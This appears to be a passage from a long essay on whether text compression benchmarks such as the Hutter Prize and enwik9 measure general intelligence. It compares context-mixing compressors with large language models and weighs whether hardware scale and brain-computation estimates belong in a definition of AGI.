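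Waser accepted the 10 bits but said they were the wrong thing to count. He argued that the file might grow only slightly, but the encoder and decoder would need "much, *MUCH* larger" knowledge to predict wording. Mahoney replied that statistical language models were already lossless and learned efficiently, though he put their grasp of language at the level of a two- or three-year-old. He challenged Waser to find a 100-character sentence with 2⁵⁰ wordings. At 1 bit per character, such a sentence contains 100 bits, so wording would have to account for 50 bits to make up half the information.

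Mahoney was probably right that wording is the smaller part of the score. But at 10 bits in 100 it is still a tenth, and an assistant doesn't need to predict it. Someone who has to tell a client that a meeting is off can choose any of the thousand sentences with that meaning. In the test, a program scores better if it predicts which one a particular writer chose, so a program that is better at predicting style could beat one that is better at predicting facts.

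Clark objected that compressing is not understanding. If he put a book in a computer and then referred to it by title a million times, the compression would be enormous, but he saw no intelligence in it. He added that people with unlimited storage would not need to compress anything and would still understand. Mahoney asked what "understanding" could mean in a computer. Clark compared it to the slope and intercept of the line through pairs of numbers plotted on a graph. "Now you are talking about compression," Mahoney replied. If a thousand points lie on a line, one can store the *x* values and the rule for finding *y*, and discard the *y* values.

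The example of the book is a weak objection to Mahoney's test. A title is a short code only for someone who already has a copy of the book, so the total size would have to include the book. Clark's point about unlimited storage is a better objection, because it shows that a mind could understand without compressing, so a poor compressor may still be intelligent. But Mahoney's test requires only that a very good compressor must understand.

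Marcus Hutter, who funds a prize for compressing Wikipedia text, gives a more concrete reason to believe this in the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*. He removes twelve words from an encyclopedia article on markup languages and asks what it takes to restore them. Simple pattern matching recovers a few. One missing word is the number of types of reference, which a reader can find by counting the types the article lists next. Other gaps need grammar or expert knowledge. The more a reader understands, the more words the writer can safely leave out. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu applied a method based purely on lossless compression to puzzles that resemble an IQ test, in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples. The method performed well. So a search for a short description can find the rule behind a puzzle, but this doesn't show that a program that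 compresses Wikipedia well has found many such rules.

Andrew Babian doubted that a system able to recognise something could also reproduce it. Very few people can draw a friend's face from memory, even though most can recognise it. Mahoney agreed that people can't turn a memory back into video, but said that nearly all computer models decompress at least as fast as they compress. He assumed that *f* would not be hard to reverse, but admitted that he wasn't certain. But *f* discards information. If it keeps only the fact that a tree stood behind the actors, the decompressor has to invent leaves that move properly in the wind. Mahoney also wanted this ability because his assistant was supposed to generate images for its owner.

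D. P. Kingma pointed out that memories are personal. People store what they see in different ways, and what they recall is closer to an impressionist painting than to a photograph. Mahoney's answer was to average over a large audience. This gives a stable score but changes what the compressor must keep. A pilot may notice mistakes in a cockpit, and a violinist may notice mistakes in the bowing. A file that satisfied both would have to contain more than either of them remembers, but a compressor can pass on average without satisfying either, because most of the audience are neither pilots nor violinists.

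Goertzel accepted "awesome compression abilities" as a test for advanced AGI, but he objected to pursuing them by gradually improving existing compressors. He wrote that this was like trying to reach the moon by improving pogo sticks, and he thought the goal needed a different kind of architecture. If he was right, a program that reached 1 bit per character might be intelligent, even though going from 1.5 to 1.4 brought nobody closer to building it. This was a serious reservation because Mahoney wanted a benchmark partly to measure progress.

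### One digit in ten thousand

Bits per character is an average, and an average can hide the failures that matter most to an employer. Suppose that one character in every 10,000 is a digit that settles a calculation, such as the total on an invoice. A reader who does the sum can predict the digit with certainty, at a cost of 0 bits. A model that can't do the sum gives each of the ten digits a probability of 1 in 10, at a cost of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Spread over 10,000 characters, the loss is

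$$\frac{3.32}{10{,}000} \approx 0.0003 \text{ bits per character}$$

A gigabyte of such text contains 100,000 of these digits. Guessing all of them blindly adds only about 42 kilobytes to a model's compressed file of 125 megabytes, but if the same model had to generate the digits itself, it would get nine in ten invoices wrong. Another model that could do every calculation but predicted commas slightly worse might well produce a longer file.

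Researchers have found the same problem in language models, which they usually score by perplexity. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token (a word or part of a word). *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) describes a task in which a model had to copy a sequence of symbols. As the sequences grew longer, the perplexity of a sequence the model could copy moved closer to that of a sequence it got wrong. The paper attributes this mainly to averaging.

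*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a measurement by Fang and colleagues, who classed about 9 per cent of the tokens in natural text as key. Perplexity on those tokens had a correlation of about −0.96 with performance on tasks, so models that predicted them better tended to perform better. Perplexity on the remaining 91 per cent had almost no correlation with performance. This supports Mahoney's belief that prediction and ability are linked, but it counts against giving every character equal weight. An examiner could score only the characters that matter, but would then have to defend a rule for choosing them, and part of the appeal of compression was that it required no such choice.

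### From predicting text to acting for a user

Mahoney's argument is sound for an ideal predictor. A machine with exactly the right probabilities for human dialogue can produce dialogue that a judge who sees only the text cannot distinguish from a person's. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) makes the same argument for a compressor that does extremely well on a very large collection of dialogue. But an encyclopedia is not a collection of dialogue, and the invoice example shows how much a machine can get wrong while falling only 0.0003 bits short of the ideal.

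Even exact probabilities describe what people say, which is sometimes false. A perfect model of human answers would make arithmetic mistakes as often as people do. Mahoney pointed out that a machine doesn't have to copy these mistakes, because it can always choose the answer people are most likely to give. This works for arithmetic, where wrong answers vary and the right one is usually the most common, but it fails wherever most people make the same mistake. Employers often pay for research to have such mistakes corrected.

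Acting for a user adds a harder problem. Suppose an employer types, "Book me on the morning flight to Lisbon." A human assistant would likely book the flight and then reply, "Done, you're on the 9.40." A perfect predictor of text would write something like that reply without having booked anything. The human assistant's reply is true because of actions that are not in the text.

Legg and Hutter reported the criticism that a powerful compressor might not easily become a general-purpose AI. Discussing two other tests in which the machine only answers set problems, they wrote that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator", because actions can change what happens next. According to the Hutter Prize's page, the missing step is decision theory. The machine predicts what would follow each available action, weighs the outcomes by how much it values them, and picks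 the best action. That requires predictions about airlines and booking systems as well as sentences, and a goal, which a compressor doesn't have.

Hutter had proved in theory that prediction and action fit together in this way. His ideal agent assumes that the shortest program consistent with everything it has observed controls its surroundings. Bowery (2006), in *Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence*, presented this result to a newsgroup as a link between compression and intelligence. David Kinny replied that the method searches through all possible programs and takes an absurdly long time, and asked what anyone could learn from it about building intelligence with realistic resources. Mahoney answered that the Hutter Prize had only the "lesser goal" of modelling language. In his essay on the benchmark, he similarly concedes that building a language model is different from building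 one that is useful for a particular purpose.

The 1999 argument could be extended to the assistant's job by having the machine compress a complete record of good assistants at work instead of an encyclopedia. The record would include every request, every command the assistants typed and every response from the booking system. An exact model of that record could compute the probability of the next action just as it computes the probability of the next word, and it would book the flight. Mahoney did not propose such a file, and a real model trained on one would still make errors. A wrong prediction during compression adds a few bits to the file, and the model makes its next prediction from the correct text. After a wrong booking, however, the machine has to continue from its mistake, perhaps in a situation that no assistant in the record had faced.

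## What compressors and language models have shown since

In September 2014, version 6 of cmix, a free compressor by the programmer Byron Knoll, met Mahoney's 2007 target for text compression. It reduced a billion characters of Wikipedia to 124,334,519 bytes including the decompressor, or 0.995 bits per character. It could restore the text in a little over three days, far less than the 20 years Mahoney had allowed. But cmix only compresses and restores files, so it could not do an assistant's work, such as answering letters or booking flights.

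### Two contests over one file

The text was enwik9, which Mahoney's *About the Test Data* defines as the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia dump of 3 March 2006. Two contests use it. Mahoney runs the Large Text Compression Benchmark, an open ranking with no prize money, and Hutter pays for the Hutter Prize.

Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by the size of the compressed file plus the size of the zipped decompressor. Entrants may use any hardware. The table lists time and memory, but neither affects the ranking.

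The Hutter Prize has stricter rules, which allow 10 GB of memory, 100 GB of temporary disk space and no graphics processor. The time limit depends on the computer's speed and is about 49 hours on one core of the committee's test laptop. The score also includes the compressor's size. The Hutter Prize's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* explains that entrants could otherwise build large tables of words by hand and store a copy in the compressor without affecting their score. Hutter prefers a short program that extracts such a table from enwik9. An improvement of at least 1 per cent wins that percentage of €500,000.

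The rules also let an entry fail on every file except enwik9. Hutter doesn't expect this to matter much, because he thinks the big gains will come from programs that learn the regularities of language, and those programs would compress other texts well too.

To convert a total into bits per character, one multiplies the bytes by eight and divides by a billion, so 125,000,000 bytes is exactly 1 bit. The sizes below come from Mahoney's benchmark and from the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*:

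| Program | Date | Contest | Total bytes | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paq8h | March 2006 | Benchmark | 147,997,335 | 1.184 |
| cmix v5 | August 2014 | Benchmark | 125,690,180 | 1.006 |
| cmix v6 | September 2014 | Benchmark | 124,334,519 | 0.995 |
| starlit | May 2021 | Prize | 115,352,938 | 0.923 |
| fast cmix | July 2023 | Prize | 114,156,155 | 0.913 |
| nncp v3.2 | October 2023 | Benchmark | 107,261,318 | 0.858 |
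| fx-cmix | February 2024 | Prize | 112,578,322 | 0.901 |
| fx2-cmix | September 2024 | Prize | 110,793,128 | 0.886 |
| cmix v21 | September 2024 | Benchmark | 108,244,767 | 0.866 |

Fabrice Bellard's nncp still led the benchmark when Mahoney updated the ranking in March 2026. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll hold the Prize record with fx2-cmix, which earned them €7,950.

The oldest row raises a problem for Mahoney's 1999 threshold of 1.3 bits, because by that standard paq8h already qualified as AI in March 2006, a year before his message to the mailing list.

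### How the winning programs predict

The Prize winners and cmix use context mixing. Many small models each predict the next bit of the file from a different part of what came before. One might use the last three characters, another the current word, and another the cell above in a table. A mixer combines their predictions and gives more weight to the models that have been doing well. If model *i* gives a probability *p*ᵢ that the next bit is 1, and has weight *w*ᵢ, the usual formula for the combined probability *p* is

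$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},\qquad s=\sum_i w_i\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Suppose one model gives a probability of 0.9 that the next bit is 1 and has a weight of 0.8, while another gives 0.6 and has a weight of 0.4. Then *s* is 0.8 × 2.20 + 0.4 × 0.41, or about 1.92, and the combined probability is 0.87. If the bit is 1, encoding it takes about 0.2 bits. The mixer then raises both weights a little, the first by more because that model's probability was further from 0.5. The decompressor repeats these steps on the text it has already restored, so it computes the same probabilities.

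Much of the remaining work is rearranging the file so that these models can predict it more easily. The programs replace common words with short codes and simplify the markup. The 2021 winner, starlit, also places similar articles next to each other, so that the models can use what they just learned from one article to predict the next. Its decompressor restores the original order by sorting the articles alphabetically by title. The changes listed for *fx2-cmix* include a new article order, a new Wikipedia transform and some natural language processing.

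These tricks can save a lot of space. Version 19 of cmix adopted ideas from starlit and a related entry, and its total fell by 4.2 megabytes, a hundred times the 42 kilobytes that guessing every invoice total would add in the earlier example. A programmer trying to win the contest should therefore work on the order of the articles before working on arithmetic.

The leading program on the benchmark, nncp, instead uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Version 3 had 199 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a network stores what it has learned. At two bytes each, they would take up 398 MB, several times the size of the whole entry, but nncp doesn't have to store them. The network starts untrained, predicts some text, and then adjusts its parameters to fit the actual text. The decompressor starts from the same point and makes identical adjustments,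 so it rebuilds the trained network as it restores the text. Compression and decompression each took about 67 hours on a powerful graphics card, which the Prize doesn't allow.

### Whether Wikipedia is too easy

A defender of the compression test could reply that these programs haven't matched people. Shannon's subjects guessed plain English, but about a quarter of enwik9 is tables, links, formatting codes and other artificial data. If that data is easy to predict, it lowers the average, so a program could score below 1 bit per character and still be worse than a person at predicting English.

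In *Analysis of dataset in the large text compression benchmark*, Mahoney (2006) tested this by removing everything a visitor to Wikipedia wouldn't see and reducing the text to lower-case letters and spaces, as Shannon had done. This left 715 MB, on which he tried 17 compressors. Most came within 3 per cent of their compression ratio on the original text, and paq8h did about 3 per cent worse. Markup is easier to predict than prose, but the filter also removed capitals and punctuation, which are harder to predict, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

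He found a bigger problem in the prose itself. Several thousand articles on American towns follow the same pattern and seem to have been generated from a table of census data. Across about 150 MB in the middle of the file, the compressed size fell from 22 per cent of the original to about 8 per cent. The articles are in ordinary English, so the filter doesn't remove them.

Both can be roughly corrected for. If 850 MB compresses to 22 per cent and 150 MB to 8 per cent, the average is 19.9 per cent, so leaving out the towns raises the figure by about a tenth. Adding 3 per cent for the markup brings the total correction to about 14 per cent. With that correction, cmix v6 would be at 1.13 bits per character, which fails Mahoney's test, and nncp v3.2 at 0.98, which passes. The first program to pass would be an earlier version of nncp, from June 2021. The date is uncertain because the corrections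 are based on compressors from 2006, and newer programs may gain more or less from the same patterns. But the defence seems only to delay the result by about seven years, since nncp can't do an assistant's work any more than cmix can.

The human score is uncertain too, and Mahoney wasn't sure how to measure people on enwik9. One of his ideas was to have a computer suggest the next word and let a person accept or replace it. Hutter uses the bottom of Shannon's range, 0.6 bits per character, to suggest that humans might compress the file to 75 MB. If that is right, every program is still far behind humans, and reaching Mahoney's target of 1 bit per character would not show human ability.

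Others suspect that the programs have learned enwik9 better than English. In *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) asked whether the entries were learning syntax, meaning or "just formatting". Fraser thought that recent ones were probably overfit to the file, meaning that they rely on peculiarities other texts don't share, but that the older PAQ8 programs didn't seem to be. Mahoney's table supports this distinction. A 2022 version of paq8px, which has no special treatment for enwik9 and leaves the articles in order, needed 125,099,359 bytes, less than 0.1% above Mahoney's line of 1 bit per character. So tailoring helps, but a general-purpose compressor can almost reach that line without it.

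A program that predicts text can also generate it. In November 2024, Knoll's gmix, a successor to cmix designed for experiments with language models, compressed enwik9 to 0.98 bits per character. It can also write text, but the user must first turn off its learning. Otherwise its output degrades into repetitive loops, presumably because each phrase it writes raises the probability it assigns to that phrase. Nothing in its training teaches it to carry out typed requests.

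### Large language models as compressors

Large language models, the programs that did become assistants, started from the same task as the compressors, which is predicting the next token. Bowery (2024), in *Kaido Orav’s fx-cmix Wins 6911€ Hutter Prize Award!*, pointed out that Prize winners had been doing this since 2006, "many years before predicting the next token was cool". A large language model learns the task from text that often contains trillions of words or parts of words. Its developers then keep the trained parameters and use them for other tasks.

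Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tested how well a language model compresses files. They combined arithmetic coding with Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and gave it files in pieces of 2,048 bytes. Chinchilla reduced enwik9 to 8.3 per cent of its size, or 0.66 bits per character, compared with 10.7 per cent for nncp. But Chinchilla's figure excludes the model itself, which takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. Including it would make the compressed file about 140 times the size of the original. *The Hutter Prize*, an episode of the programming podcast CoRecursive, describes a similar result, in which a language model beats every record but wins no prize.

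Chinchilla's training text included Wikipedia, so it may have memorised parts of the file. Hutter's rule of counting the program's size guards against this. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for Chinchilla's results on images and audio, since its developers had trained it mainly on text. It compressed small pieces of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their original size, compared with 58.5 per cent for the standard PNG format, and recorded speech to 16.4 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for the audio format FLAC. To do this, Chinchilla had to pick up the patterns in each piece as it went along. That is a modest kind of generality, but the Prize doesn't require even this much, since an entry doesn't have to handle images at all.

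Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested whether better compressors also give better answers. They measured how many bits per character about 30 public language models needed to encode recent web pages, computer code and mathematical papers, chosen to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. They compared these figures with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. The correlation was about −0.95 in each area, so models that needed fewer bits almost always scored higher.

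This is the best evidence for Mahoney's belief that prediction measures ability, but it comes only from language models trained on very large and varied collections of text. Among such models, a lower bit count probably means that a model has learned more of the same sort of thing. A different kind of program, such as the context-mixing compressor cmix, wouldn't necessarily have the abilities of a language model with the same score. The benchmarks also consisted of set questions, so they didn't test whether a model could keep a calendar or recover from a bad booking.

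In *Lossless data compression by large models* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Li and colleagues used large models to compress text, images, video and audio. The compressed text was about a third of the size produced by Mahoney's zpaq, a strong conventional compressor. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2025), Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues used much smaller models, with only millions of parameters, and counted the parameters as part of the compressed size. They trained the models on 165 GB of data, then tested them on a gigabyte of each data type from sources outside the training data. Even so, some models beat standard compressors. On audio, the best total was 49 per cent of the original size, compared with 54 per cent for FLAC.

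### The charge for model size

Counting a model's size toward the total rules out large pre-trained models. The best total for enwik9 is 107 MB, so a model that takes up more than that can't beat it even if it predicts every character perfectly. Small pre-trained models can still compete. A recent Prize submission, *cmix-obias*, includes 23,002 bytes of parameters that its developer trained beforehand.

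The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* (2026) that this has made the contest irrelevant to modern AI. Gwern's example is a model that is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves an extra 0.01 bits on each byte of text. There are eight bits in a byte, so the saving is 0.00125 bytes for every byte compressed. To recover the terabyte, the model would have to compress

$$\frac{10^{12}}{0.00125}=8\times10^{14}\text{ bytes},$$

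which is 800 terabytes. On enwik9 it would save 1.25 MB, at a cost of 1,000,000 MB. Gwern jokes that the Prize would rate GPT-5 "stupider than a cat". The joke is about `cat`, a command that prints a file without compressing it at all.

Gwern says the contest has also had little visible influence on mainstream AI, except that researchers use its files as convenient test data. He sees nncp as a hint of what happens without the restrictions, since this small transformer took the lead on Mahoney's benchmark once the benchmark allowed graphics cards. Its success is evidence about the architecture, but not about what a large pre-trained model could do, because nncp has to learn English from scratch each time.

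Hutter answers in his FAQ that developers can train a network during compression, as Bellard does, or the contest can move to a much larger collection of text. He also warns that large pre-trained networks may appear better only because they have seen the test data. The Chinchilla result shows that this worry is reasonable.

Gwern proposes a contest in which programs predict text that doesn't exist yet. Entrants would submit their systems, and the organisers would later run them, with a fixed amount of computing power, on new edits to Wikipedia. Each system would see the current champion's predictions and score only for improving on them. A model could then be as large as its developers liked, and copying the champion would earn nothing. Knowing which facts are about to go out of date also takes more knowledge of the world than arranging old articles in a good order. But a system that couldn't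 correct an article could still win by predicting that someone else would.

Mahoney's 2007 test has the same difficulty as the Prize, because it also counts the decompressor's size. The test passes cmix, which can't assist anyone, and fails a language model that drafts letters and writes software, because the model's parameters take up hundreds of gigabytes. This limit on size and training excluded the programs that turned out to be useful. Whether a definition of AGI should limit computing power is a separate question.

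### From predicting text to doing what someone asks

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks learning to predict text was enough to produce general intelligence. He told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, "We got AGI when we started to have language." Language models, like chess programs, learn one task, but he considers predicting text special because it requires grammar and extensive knowledge of the world. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. In a 2023 essay, he and Peter Norvig had already argued that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things their developers hadn't directly trained them to do.

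People are a poor guide to how language and reasoning are related in language models. Musser notes that patients who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning, so one can ask them to do an open-ended range of things.

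His argument is close to Mahoney's, and cmix is a problem for both because it predicts English text at least roughly as well as Mahoney's target required but has no open-ended list of abilities. Agüera y Arcas could answer that cmix hasn't mastered language, because it gets its score from spelling, common phrases and repeated formats. That seems right. Perhaps the abilities that matter only appear at much lower scores, somewhere between nncp's 0.86 bits and Chinchilla's 0.66. If so, the idea behind the compression test would still hold, and Mahoney's mistake would have been to set the target score too high.

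But a lower target wouldn't be enough, because the best predictor isn't always the best assistant. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-3, an OpenAI model trained to predict text. When asked to explain something to a child, such a model may continue with more requests of the same sort, since lists of requests are common on the internet. The researchers first trained the model to imitate good responses written by contractors. The contractors then ranked several of the model's responses to the same request. A second model learned to predict those rankings, and the researchers used its scores to train the first model further.

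People preferred the responses of a further-trained version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original, which had 175 billion. The larger model was much better at predicting text, but the smaller one was more likely to do what the user had asked. Further training can also make a model's probabilities less accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers to exam questions closely matched how often it was right before this training, but matched much less well afterwards. A compressor needs accurate probabilities, so the training that made GPT-4 a better assistant may well have made it a worse compressor.

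Tools have also let models do more. Developers can connect a model to a booking system and train it to send the right command, read the reply and try again if the flight is full. Agüera y Arcas points out that models can now use other programs to make up for their weaknesses. A model that is bad at sums can use a calculator to total an invoice instead of predicting the answer.

The narrow compressor and the general assistant use the same basic method, since both can be transformers that predict the next piece of text. The compressor learns from one encyclopedia and uses what it learns only to restore that encyclopedia. The assistant learns from a far wider range of text, keeps what it learns, and is then trained further to carry out requests, with tools that let its answers change something outside the conversation. The broad training probably matters most. Teaching nncp to follow instructions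 probably wouldn't make it a useful assistant, because its network was trained on a billion characters of Wikipedia, which include hardly anything resembling a request. But GPT-3 was trained on a wide range of text and still needed the later training before it reliably did what people asked. Bits per character can measure part of what a model has learned from text, but an employer still has to test the model on some work to find out whether it can do the job.

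## Whether hardware scale belongs in the definition

Mahoney's human-assistant definition sets no limit on hardware, but it requires the AI to be "at least as fast" as the assistant, so whether an AI qualifies still depends on the machine it runs on. Morris and colleagues leave hardware out altogether. Other writers have wanted an AGI to have at least the computing power of a brain, to use far less computing power than today's models do, or to cost less than a worker's wages.

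### The same program on a slower machine

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a convenient example because its size is public. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which the model uses 104 billion for each token. Each parameter used takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 2.1 × 10¹¹ operations. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gives its speed as 62 tokens a second, or about 1.3 × 10¹³ operations a second for one user.

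Suppose a human assistant takes 30 minutes to reconcile a month's expenses. A model has to produce 60,000 tokens to do the same job, including its reasoning and its commands to the spreadsheet. At 62 tokens a second, it finishes in 16 minutes and meets Mahoney's definition. On a machine a tenth as fast, the same model produces the same spreadsheet but takes 2 hours and 41 minutes, so it doesn't meet the definition.

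If a job takes *N* tokens, each token takes *c* operations, and the assistant needs *T* seconds, the machine's speed *R* has to satisfy

$$R \ge \frac{Nc}{T} = \frac{60{,}000 \times 2.1\times10^{11}}{1{,}800} \approx 7\times10^{12}\ \text{operations per second.}$$

This ignores the time the model spends reading. The phrase "at least as fast" therefore sets a minimum for hardware that differs for every program and every job. A better program that needed only 6,000 tokens would pass on the slow machine.

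More computing power can also improve accuracy. Kimi K3 has three levels of reasoning effort, and at the higher levels it generally reasons at greater length before answering. With a 30-minute deadline, the model would have to cut its reasoning short on the slow machine, and it might leave mistakes in the spreadsheet that it would have caught on the fast one.

How much speed matters depends on whether anyone is waiting. A caller who asks "Is Thursday any good?" won't wait four minutes for an answer, so a machine that slow can't do a telephone assistant's job. But if an employer wants the expenses done by tomorrow, finishing them in 161 minutes is as good as finishing them in 16.

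### A machine to rival the brain

Gubrud's 1997 definition required systems to "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", so working as fast as a human assistant would not be enough. There are decent reasons for such a minimum. Gubrud was writing about war, where slow planners lose. The brain is also the only proven example of general intelligence, so claims to have matched it on far less powerful hardware deserve suspicion. And people can measure hardware before the software exists, which makes a hardware minimum useful for forecasting.

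But the condition is vague. *Nanotechnology and International Security* points out that signals in electronic computers already travelled a million times faster than signals in neurons. If "speed" means signal speed, ordinary computers met that part of the definition in 1997. If it means the total amount of computation, applying the definition requires an estimate of how much a brain does.

Mahoney made such an estimate on the AGI mailing list in April 2008. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with about 10⁴ synapses (connections) each, or 10¹⁵ synapses in total. He allowed one bit per synapse and a response time of 100 milliseconds, or ten updates a second. Copying a brain would then take 10¹⁶ operations a second.

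Steve Richfield, another member, disputed nearly every step. He had heard from laboratory researchers that fewer than 1 per cent of synapses have any effect, which would reduce the total. But he thought the working ones did precise analogue computation worth much more than one bit each, which would raise it. He admitted he had no written evidence.

Later estimates haven't settled the matter. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. One adds up the computation needed to model neurons and synapses. Another takes a part of the brain that programs can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up the computation they use to the whole brain. A third uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations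 (arithmetic on numbers with decimal places) per second are more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software.

Steven Byrnes argues for a lower figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, calling 10¹⁴ a "very conservative upper bound", which is about what one gaming graphics card can do. A commenter replied that only a few synapses are active at any moment, and that graphics cards handle such scattered activity differently from a brain. Researchers who want to simulate the brain itself get much higher figures. Grace (2015) cites 10¹⁸ from Sandberg and Bostrom for a network of spiking neurons, and *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a range that extends slightly higher. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses Mahoney's figure of 10¹⁶, but only as a convention.

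| Estimate | What the computer would do | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Mahoney, 2008 | Copy the brain's processing | 10¹⁶ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, cited by Grace | Simulate a spiking network | 10¹⁸ |
| Carlsmith | Match the brain's performance | 10¹⁵, with 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible |
| Byrnes | Run a human-level AGI | 10¹⁴ at most |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | Model the whole brain digitally | 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
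| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | Serve as a unit of comparison | 10¹⁶ |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the computer is supposed to do. A simulation has to reproduce the neurons, while a machine that does the brain's work may use a different method. The amount of detail in a simulation matters too. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), a simulation that divides each neuron into five compartments would need a cluster close in capability to Colossus, xAI's giant AI computer. Carlsmith warns that none of his methods shows the minimum computing power needed.

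A definition that sets a minimum hardware scale would have to pick one of these numbers. Kimi K3 performs 1.3 × 10¹³ operations a second for one user, which reaches only the bottom of Carlsmith's range. But Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators (chips built for AI). Even if each performed only 10¹⁴ operations a second, together they would perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵, which is above Carlsmith's central estimate.

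If the definition includes hardware scale, it is unclear whether to count the whole cluster or one user's share. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, imagines one model on one cluster holding conversations for a hundred virtual friends. Each friend might rival a brain in scale if the whole cluster counts, but perhaps none would if only its share does.

Morris and colleagues criticise Gubrud's clause for describing how a system works as well as what it can do. They point to transformers, which succeed without learning the way people do. A minimum hardware scale could also exclude more efficient systems. If a programmer found a way to do the same work with a thousandth of the computing power, the improved system might no longer count as AGI.

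### A billion bits and a quadrillion synapses

In October 2007 another member of the mailing list, J Storrs Hall, asked what the biggest technical gap was between existing AI and AGI. Mahoney answered that, in hindsight, researchers had never had enough hardware and had not known it at any time since the 1950s. He thought they might again be short of hardware without knowing it. Landauer had estimated human long-term memory at 10⁹ bits, while the brain had about 10¹⁵ synapses. At one bit per synapse, the brain had a million times more storage than it seemed to use. Mahoney added that both numbers were so uncertain that the gap might not exist.

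Ed Porter thought 10⁹ bits was an absurdly low estimate of human knowledge. With proper indexing, he wrote, that many bits would hold only about a million items and links, and he believed the best-selling video games used 10 to 40 times as much. His own guess was 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ bits. He blamed the low figure on researchers' decades of working with small computers, which had led them to expect small answers.

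Vladimir Nesov defended the gap, arguing that a brain can't predict which events will turn out to be connected, so it needs a great many groups of synapses available to detect connections. Most of them never detect any, but the brain couldn't learn without them. Mahoney suggested in 2008 that much of the excess might be duplication. The early stages of vision use huge numbers of nearly identical filters, each covering a different part of the visual field, whereas a computer can store one filter and move it across the picture.

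If that is right, a machine could match human knowledge with far less memory than the brain has. Byrnes later gave an estimate between the two, of at most about 100 billion bits of learned information in 100 trillion synapses. Kimi K3 stores its parameters at four bits each, or about 1.1 × 10¹³ bits in total. That is ten thousand times Landauer's figure and near the bottom of Porter's range.

Mahoney also estimated the hardware needed for language alone. His compression experiments suggested that modelling a gigabyte of text would take considerably more than a few gigabytes of memory. He guessed at least 10¹² bits, and about 10¹³ operations a second to use them. Kimi K3 needs about ten times that memory and, at 62 tokens a second, almost exactly that speed. The match in speed is partly luck, since Moonshot could serve the model faster or slower. But Mahoney made his guess eighteen years earlier,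 and a model of roughly the size he described can also interpret pictures and write software.

### Larry Page's prediction

At a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science on 16 February 2007, Google co-founder Larry Page predicted that AI would be "a lot of computation" and not so much clever algorithms (Modha, 2007, *Google and AI*). His evidence was human DNA, which takes up about 600 MB when compressed. That is smaller than a modern operating system, and it includes the instructions for building a brain. Page concluded that the brain's algorithms probably weren't very complicated.

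A week later, Bowery (2007), in *Google Founder*, posted a transcript to the Hutter Prize's discussion group. He accepted that finding the best compressed form of human knowledge might take enormous computing power, but wrote that the Prize limits the resources for decompression because Google also had to answer queries quickly.

Mahoney tended to agree with Page. Google had the money, the computers and a commercial motive, and it didn't have to learn as efficiently as a person. His example was a program that judges whether a sentence makes sense by looking for the same words in a large collection of text. With 1 GB of text, it would seldom exactly match more than about three words in a row, but with 10 TB it could match about five. Mahoney didn't call this AI, but he thought it got closer, and he saw no reason for Google to avoid brute force if it worked.

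His figures also show how quickly that method runs out. Ten thousand times as much text adds two words, so each extra word takes about a hundred times as much. At that rate, matching a whole sentence of 20 words would take

$$10^{13}\ \text{bytes}\times 100^{15} = 10^{43}\ \text{bytes,}$$

which nobody will ever store. Bowery made a similar objection two days later. Page wanted a search engine that gave the perfect answer to any question, and Bowery argued that looking things up in huge tables couldn't produce one unless a short program that explained the data had generated the tables.

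Page was largely right about how much computation is needed, and Bowery was right about how to use it. Training a language model takes an immense amount of computation, which goes into learning patterns that also apply to sentences nobody has written before. Better methods still help, and Moonshot AI attributes a roughly 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over its previous large model to changes in architecture, training and data.

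Page's prediction about how people would build AI doesn't make hardware part of the definition. If somebody had built the same AI on a laptop, it would have been just as intelligent, even though his prediction would have been wrong.

### Bach's case for less data and less computing

Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to consume the whole internet or use vast computing power on the simplest query, as today's models do. He said it would be "much more compact than us", would have read far less, and would learn and reason better.

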